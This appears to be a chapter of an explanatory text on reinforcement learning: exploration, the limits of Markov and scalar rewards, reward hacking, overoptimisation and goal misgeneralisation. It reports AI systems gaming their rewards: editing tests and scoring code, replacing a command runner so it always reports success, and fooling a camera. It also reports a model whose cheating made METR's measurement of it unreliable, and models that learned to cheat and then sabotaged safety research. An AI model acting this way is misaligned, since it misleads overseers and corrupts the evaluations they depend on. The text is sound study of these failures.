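An agent may also explore without any numerical bonus. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which thirteen agents each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, read text descriptions of its surroundings, and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the experimenters reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept the files it had written.

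The agents had no task or reward, but each was told in a file that it was "naturally curious" and easily bored. They built towers, spelled out names in cubes and bowled with the rock. Eight climbed the Spire, the island's highest point. Six discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known.

The experimenters then gave each agent, and thirteen fresh copies with empty notes, an hour on each of four tasks. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the fresh copies. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the fresh copies. The experienced agents were also more likely to land a thrown block on the Spire. They had no advantage at building one tall tower, and two of them did worse at it than every fresh copy.

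Both groups used the same model weights, so the difference had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the files. One agent had noted that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change significantly. Another agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. Its tallest towers improved after the researchers removed that note.

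The experiment therefore shows that written notes can carry specific skills from one session to the next without further training. It gives no evidence that the agents became better at exploring in general, because all the tasks took place on the same island. The agents' ability to plan experiments and understand the notes still came from their trained weights. The fresh copies had no practice, so the comparison can't show whether free exploration is better than 30 hours of practice on assigned tasks. Infobae's *MIT descubre que los agentes de IA sin tareas asignadas comienzan a* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, found the behaviour striking but wanted more evidence about the cognitive processes behind it.

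### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model is much less likely than an untrained one to need such a bonus. If a language model makes each of the ten choices in the opening example correctly 90% of the time, it completes the sequence in 35% of attempts. At 50% per choice, it still succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in a million for random choice. Developers of coding agents and robots can often do without a novelty bonus because they start from pretrained models or human demonstrations and choose tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

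Pretrained agents can also learn an unfamiliar environment quickly. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a survival game in which the agent must remember the map, recipes and hazards from one episode to the next. Within five episodes, GPT-6 Astra matched the top human player's best score, and Claude Opus 5 came within 1% of it. The result comes from a single game with a fixed map, and the game's score gives the agent some guidance.

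Without such guidance, training on tasks may even discourage exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a language model trained only on task rewards, which was given no goal and up to 50 steps to explore a simulated bedroom. It stopped after one step without opening any drawers, then wrote that it needed to explore more. The paper proposes including exploration in the training. This is one example, but it fits how RL works, since a model rewarded only for completing tasks has had no reason to learn to explore when it has no task.

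*BYOL-Explore* (2022) used a world model's prediction error both to train the model and to reward the agent, and outperformed Pathak's method and the random network on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the random network to make its bonus more consistent. Such work matters most for agents that learn without pretraining, like the "superlearner" that Ineffable Intelligence plans to build. That agent will have no human knowledge to improve its first guesses, so its designers will need another way to lead it to rewards it would almost never find by chance.

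## Why an intended goal is hard to write as a reward

An agent that explores well will find whatever behavior brings reward, whether or not its designers wanted it. Rewarding only the behavior they want is hard because some goals can't be expressed as a number given at each step. Even when a goal can be, designers may have no good way to measure it, so they reward something easier to measure instead.

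### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Most RL methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks such a reward can convey. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept and has to convey this to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. She succeeds if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. They prove that this is impossible for some tasks. For example, if Alice wants Bob to keep moving in the same direction across a grid but doesn't mind which direction he picks, no Markov reward meets this condition.

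As a smaller example, suppose a kitchen robot gets a clean red cloth and a clean blue one each morning. It dries the dishes and then wipes the board used for raw meat. Its owner doesn't mind which cloth it uses for each job, as long as it doesn't use the same one for both. The owner tries a reward of 1 for drying the dishes with the red cloth and 1 for wiping the board with the blue one.

| Dishes | Board | Acceptable? | Total reward |
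|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 2 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 |
| Red | Red | No | 1 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 |

One acceptable routine scores highest and the other scores lowest. Together, the two acceptable routines use each cloth once on each job, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs always have the same combined score. Therefore, no choice of numbers can make both acceptable routines score higher than both unacceptable ones.

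The owner can either choose a single acceptable routine and reward only that, or have the state record which cloth the robot used on the dishes. With that record, a reward for switching cloths depends only on the current state and action. The designer's original description of the state left out this information, and many failures of this kind can be fixed by adding what is missing to the state.

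Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. This shows that such tasks aren't rare, but people don't choose their goals at random, so this is weak evidence of how often designers will face them.

They also provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm is hard to use because Alice has to say which policies she accepts. Even four states and three actions give 3⁴ = 81 policies that don't involve chance, and a kitchen would have far too many for anyone to go through.

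They also show that for some tasks, a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore have to know which environment Bob will work in before she can write his reward. This result matters more than the previous one to anyone who trains agents in thousands of generated worlds.

### The conditions under which a reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may differ from step to step, represents those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

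- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does when a coin toss might bring chocolate instead of either fruit.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by that step's discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The step can shrink a preference but can't reverse it.

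All but the last, temporal indifference, come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Those are enough to give every whole history a number. A designer could then reward the agent at each step for the change in that number, but calculating the reward might require the entire history. Temporal indifference removes that need. The cloth owner's preferences violate it, because the better cloth for the board is whichever one was not used on the dishes.

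Some ordinary requests violate the other conditions. Suppose the owner wants as much cleaning as possible, with an average of no more than one broken plate a week. The robot's careful setting does 4 units of cleaning a week and breaks one plate. Its fast setting does 10 units and breaks two, so the owner chooses the careful setting. Now suppose a coin toss decides each week whether the robot works at all. The careful setting then averages 2 units and half a plate, and the fast one averages 5 units and one plate. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the fast setting. Adding the same chance of idleness to both settings reversed the owner's preference, which violates independence.

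*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* concludes that such constraints fall outside its account of goals. A sceptic can conclude instead that the account is too narrow, because people and regulators ask for things like limits on average damage.

### Several values in one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to expressing reward as a single number. An agent outside a board game has to balance several aims at once, and they argue that it should receive a separate reward for each. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of aims, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can't pick out every sensible compromise.

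Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and the third scores 4 for each. If the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that add up to 1, the third policy always gets 4, while at least one of the others gets 5 or more. An owner who wants a tolerable level of both speed and care therefore can't make the third policy optimal by adjusting the weights.

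The owner could instead make the reward the lower of the two scores. The policies would then get 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced one would do best. This reward is still a single number, and the training code can give it at the end of the day if the state includes the running scores. The example is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out a single reward.

A strict ranking of values is harder to express as a single reward. Someone may hold that no amount of cleaning justifies any extra danger to a child, however small. In general, no single number can represent such a ranking, which violates continuity. But an owner who followed this rule exactly could never let the robot boil water, so the rule may not describe what anyone wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* accepts that separate rewards can express more goals than one reward can, but says that each extra goal breaks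 at least one of the five conditions. The disagreement is then about whether a reasonable goal must satisfy all five.

Vamplew and colleagues also cite animals, in which hunger, thirst and pain appear to drive behaviour separately and the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. A reward that depends on the state can account for at least the changing value of food, because the animal's body is part of the environment and the same meal can give more reward when the stomach is empty.

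Their practical argument is stronger. Separate rewards let people see how an agent trades off its goals and change the balance later without retraining it from scratch. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. An agent that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could recognise that it is unsure which trade-off people want, and then ask someone or shut down. An agent with only a total reward could report less about the trade-off, giving its owners less information for correcting it. A choice still has to be made, because the agent can carry out only one action at a time, but separate rewards let people compare the alternatives first.

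They also point out that Silver and colleagues' pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make more. Separate rewards would help only with the values that somebody remembered to include, so a list of twenty that omits the parrot would give the agent no more reason to spare it than a single reward does.

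### What counts as reward hacking

Designers usually train on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that they would use if they could measure it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the totals that a policy $\pi$ can expect from each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

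$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would look like progress during training because it raises the total proxy reward, but it would lower the total true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although those two rooms are truly worth twice as much. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom and forgets only the kitchen, the proxy seems safe. The robot can choose among eight sets of rooms, and the proxy never scores one set above another that is truly worth more.

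That safety disappears once the robot can leave a choice to chance.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin and clean the attic if it lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy ranks the coin-tossing policy above the one that cleans the kitchen, and the true reward ranks it below.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with almost every proxy. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. The result still holds for only the policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

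The proof is simplest for policies that can choose at random each morning what to do that day. Cleaning all three rooms is best on both rewards, with a true total of 3 and a proxy total of 2, and cleaning nothing is worst on both. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a third of the true maximum but none of the proxy maximum. Cleaning everything one day in six and nothing on the other days earns a sixth of each maximum, which lies between those two fractions. Its true total is 0.5, below the kitchen's 1, but its proxy total is about 0.33, above the kitchen's 0. A mixture like this produces opposite rankings whenever a policy's two fractions differ. If the fractions are equal for every policy, both rewards rank all the policies identically.

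The theorem guarantees that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse one. The coin-tossing robot would probably learn to clean the attic every day and then the bedroom too, which has a true value of 2 out of 3. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, since it also counts cases that would worry nobody. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to come across that policy in training.

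Even so, the result means designers can't write a narrow reward for a narrow task and know from its form alone that it won't conflict with anything else they value. They have to get safety by limiting which policies the agent can adopt or how strongly training optimizes the reward, so it's important to know what happens as optimization gets stronger.

### Stronger agents and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a response to COVID, insulin for a diabetic patient and the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a related quantity instead of the intended one, or measured the intended quantity in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues then trained agents of increasing ability, mostly by enlarging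 their neural networks.

In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys and used the average speed of all the cars as a proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the traffic on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50 kilometres an hour, the average is 50. If it stays put and the rest do 60, the average rises to 19 × 60 / 20 = 57, even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

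The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of these drops.

The other four proxies caused no such fall. One of them rewarded an agent playing *Riverraid* for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks scored higher on both measures. The proxy was reasonable, but a few agents found a bug in the simulator that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which let them survive without shooting.

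These were small networks trained from scratch, but later work finds a similar relation with size in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 0.48 in a model with seven billion parameters and 0.65 in one with 14 billion. Visible hacking appeared only in models that could predict what the flawed evaluator would accept. This ability is plausibly a precondition, since an agent that can't tell what an evaluator overlooks can exploit it only by accident.

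More training on the same reward doesn't correct the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) rewrites a set of classic RL safety puzzles as text, each with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. Before any training on the puzzles, language models already did well on the observed reward and badly on the hidden one. RL then widened the gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models started out competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before trying safer ones, and prompting them to explore more did not solve this. So the head start from pretraining, which makes RL practical, can also lead an agent directly to the flaw in its reward.

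### True quality that rises and then falls

A designer who can't measure the true reward can't tell when it falls. To get around this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgments. They used this model to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the large model.

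They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from that of the original language model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and they wrote $d$ for its square root. One of their methods was simply to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy liked best. For this method the true reward, counted from its starting level, followed

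$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the true reward is 0.8 at $d = 1$ and peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. It falls back to 0.8 at $d = 4$ and to nothing at $d = 5$, while the proxy score may still be climbing. With RL the last term is $\beta \log d$ instead of $\beta d$, and the curve also rises and then falls.

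Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. However, the "true" reward in these experiments came from another network, which may be easier for a proxy to imitate than human judgments.

Random error explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus noise, with equal variance in each. An answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, because selecting high scores also selects errors that happened to be positive. With well-behaved noise, though, higher scores would still mean better answers on average, so such noise can't explain why quality eventually declines.

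Optimising a proxy reward lowers true quality only if the proxy's errors favour a particular kind of answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this by splitting the proxy into true quality and a spurious feature that happened to earn credit in the training data, such as a confident tone. Suppose the proxy gives quality a weight of 0.7 and confidence a weight of 0.3. A good but hesitant answer, with 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for confidence, scores 0.66. A worse but very confident answer, with 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for confidence, scores higher, at 0.69. This flaw hardly matters at first if few of the original model's answers are extremely confident, but it matters more as optimisation makes such answers common.

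Proxies do not always produce a curve of this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of answers is correct, so optimising the proxy does no harm. The harm from a proxy depends on whether its errors favour the behaviour that training is likely to find.

Better proxies move the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much true reward any method can gain from a given number of comparisons:

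$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that the training allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is large, the gain is at most about 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and about 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation does not raise the limit and risks a decline in true quality. A law of this form closely fitted the results of experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and up to 300,000 comparisons.

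Changing the method doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. The pattern also appears when a language model scores answers against a rubric. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72%. One cause, identified in *MetaRubric* (2026), is that the scoring model often gave credit for a criterion that nothing in the answer met, and training rewarded those omissions. The "true" scores in both papers come from stricter tests, not patients' health, so a fall in them is strong evidence of a gap between two scorers but weaker evidence of worse medical advice.

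Gao and colleagues seem to contradict Pan and colleagues on whether larger policies exploit a flawed reward more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with six billion parameters did not over-optimise any more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true performance of both peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. The environment may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues' policies could only write an answer for a fixed reward model to score. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, the car on the slip road could change the traffic that the reward was measuring, and the larger networks learned to exploit this.

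### The scorer is part of the world

The environments that teach an agent the most also tend to offer the most ways to obtain reward without doing what the designers wanted. No move in Go changes how the game counts a win, so AlphaZero could win only by playing well. An agent that repairs software needs to read files, run commands and edit code, but it can use the same abilities to edit a test or write a program that recognises when somebody is testing it. Removing these abilities would make the environment safer, but the agent would learn much less. Even if intelligence can emerge under many different rewards, a flawed reward in a rich environment can produce an agent that is very good at exploiting the flaw.

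*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is flawed, as with the traffic agent that favored speed, from cases where the reward is reasonable but the world contains a glitch or omission, as with the motionless plane. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by rewriting it and a flawed world by repairing a bug or adding a constraint. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the rules of the world together define the task.

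The code or person that calculates the reward is also part of the environment, so an agent may be able to interfere with it, which researchers call reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted score as the proxy and the uncorrupted one as the true reward. They cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to fool its reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), as the pressure to score well increases, language models go from exploiting a judge's biases to tampering with tests, software interfaces or the channels through which the evaluator observes the models.

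Keeping the tests on another machine blocks the simplest kind of tampering, but the agent must still be able to influence its reward, because a reward that didn't depend on its actions would teach it nothing. Designers have to let good work raise the reward and try to block every other way of raising it. This is harder when the agent can do more, because there are more ways to block.

The usual training method reinforces rare tricks especially strongly. Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a coding task that is too hard for it. Seven fail, and the eighth passes by altering the tests. The mean reward is 0.125, so GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125. In the earlier example with three successes, each pass received only +0.625. Tasks that are impossible because of a bug are worse, since a model can pass them only by exploiting a flaw in the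 verifier. Bugs made more than a tenth of the tasks in *Agent World Model* impossible.

A wider world can also help designers because it can include more of the consequences they care about, such as customers complaining when a repaired program loses their data. The reward can then take those consequences into account. Whether this benefit outweighs the additional ways to cheat depends on how quickly designers find them compared with the agent. The agent has an advantage because it may make millions of attempts and needs only one to work.

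There is some evidence that RL increases cheating in practice. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with large-scale RL, hacked its reward substantially more often. The comparison is well chosen, but it covers only one pair of models, and RL may have changed other things about R1-Zero, including its ability to find exploits.

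Similar behaviour now makes it harder to measure what AI systems can do. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, reported in 2025 that some models had raised their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by finding the answers used to check their work. In June 2026, METR could not reliably estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, because the model had cheated. An evaluator can count such attempts as failures or successes, or leave them out, but in each case the evaluator still won't know what the model could have done without cheating.

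The models received no reward for passing these tests. They behaved as one would expect of agents that had earned reward by similar means in training, but outsiders can't confirm that they were trained this way. An agent may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward contains no mistake.

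## How environment and reward shape the goals an agent learns

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agent played CoinRun, a platform game that other researchers had used to test skill on new levels. The designers wanted it to reach the coin, and it earned a reward of 10 for doing so and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

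This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The test score alone can make this look like partial success. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and, after passing it, kept moving to the right.

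Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates value gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates value had learned different substitutes for the coin.

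### Goals that earn the same reward

The training algorithm adjusts the network using only the actions the agent took and the rewards that followed. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training level also earn the same rewards, so nothing in the data favours either.

| Situation | Agent that heads for the coin | Agent that heads right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level (training) | Reward 10 | Reward 10 |
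| Coin halfway, on the only path (test) | Reward 10 | Reward 10, by accident |
| Coin halfway, on a ledge off the path (test) | Reward 10 | Reward 0 |

More training on the first kind of level can't determine which agent the designers get. The outcome depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitute goals that rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, keys open chests and only opening a chest earns reward. An agent trained where keys were scarce still collected every key when keys were plentiful, although half of them were useless.

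It is difficult to predict which features an agent will favour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Designers therefore can't rely on a general rule about whether agents favour colour or shape, even in simple mazes.

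### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, even though it lost points at each wrong sphere and could observe its own reward. In training, it had never needed to use a negative reward as a sign that its guide was wrong.

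When researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of ability, and it hurt the score less. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the wrong guide kept losing points.

Language models can make the same kind of error without any RL. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model requests the values of two unknown variables and then computes a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking a question first. A single example without unknowns would have ruled out the second.

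### Variety that separates the goals

In CoinRun's 100,000 training levels, almost everything varied except the coin's position at the end of the level. More such levels would only have made the agent better at running to the end. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of training levels.

Two per cent is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it may therefore stop at the wrong goal whenever

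$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

If the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, even though it encounters many mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In the experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal in this game until the cheese was outside the corner in about 10% of levels. In a similar game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

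Selecting levels by regret can make those rare mazes common. If the mouse ignores cheese away from the corner, its regret there is high, so a program that selects for high regret will keep choosing such mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any mixture of those levels. In the corner game, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods they tested learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were separating levels.

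The guarantee depends on a good estimate of regret. In the game of keys and chests, one method that estimated the best possible score from past attempts did worse than random selection. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, the same method worked at every rate of separating levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. The guarantee also requires the reward to be right in the rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

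### Situations the agent creates

A more capable agent can also create situations that its training never covered. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that it always gained by chopping faster, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it was good enough, it cleared almost all the trees and earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that a cleared forest never regrew, the agent wiped out the trees for good.

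The variety in a richer environment breaks accidental correlations between the intended goal and its substitutes. But the environment also teaches abilities that let the agent reach new situations, such as a bare forest, where the remaining substitutes lead to different behaviour from the intended goal. Which effect is larger depends on whether designers can produce those situations in training before the agent produces them in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful, because more capable systems should also be better at finding levels that expose a wrong goal. But this search can cover only the worlds that its generator or simulator can represent.

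Greater ability can make outcomes worse when an agent has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

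An agent's earlier rewards matter as well as its latest one. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes, 12 to reach a single object and 96 to reach one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes not seen in training. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object was enough to predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

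Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences. These are small networks, but the finding matters for language models, which go through several kinds of training in sequence. Someone who knows only the final reward may not be able to predict what such a model will pursue.

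### Whether agents come to seek reward itself

Under common training algorithms, reward changes an agent's network so that similar actions become more likely in similar situations. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that many people misunderstand this role when they expect a sufficiently capable agent to pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing images of rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the habits of noticing rubbish and carrying it to the bin. If nothing the robot does depends on the button, the robot has no interest in the button for training to strengthen.

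Turner thinks that even if the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have little reason to press it. A robot that had learned to care about clearing rubbish would avoid being trained to press buttons, because rubbish would then stay on the floor.

One objection to Turner's argument is that training selects agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the blue wall behind the bin. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their main aim. The problem seen in CoinRun also limits Turner's argument. "Get reward" fits every training episode as well as "clear the rubbish" does, so we can't rule it out from the rewards alone. His argument therefore depends on which goal the agent learns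 first.

Whether reward becomes the agent's target also depends on the algorithm. Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. AlphaZero is a plausible example, since it searches ahead for moves that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes those aims. Once training ends, the agent still aims for certain states, but the measure no longer shapes its aims. In an agent that keeps learning, both happen at once.

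Language models pose the most serious difficulty for Turner's argument. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he withdraws his claim that agents won't know about reward early in training. Pretraining data includes text about reward, so a model may already produce thoughts about reward when RL begins, and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it without deliberate encouragement.

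Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually pushed Claude towards changing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but an agent could also seek reward without tampering, by choosing whichever answer it expects to score best. Turner distinguishes between seeking reward and completing a task in an unintended way, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program. Observers often can't tell the two apart from behaviour, and when a model writes about getting a high reward, that may just mean doing well.

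Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, studied how far reward-hacking habits carry over to new environments. They used RL to train two open-weight language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, in varied coding environments with exploitable flaws. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with one that always reported success. Both also cheated more in some unfamiliar environments, but they often gave up after one trick, even where a little searching would have revealed how the environment calculated the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had probably learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. A strong drive for reward should have increased cheating more evenly across environments, although longer training might still create such a drive.

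### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks could make a model misbehave much more widely. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the team told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it with RL in Anthropic's own coding environments, where those methods earned reward, and tested it on unrelated tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

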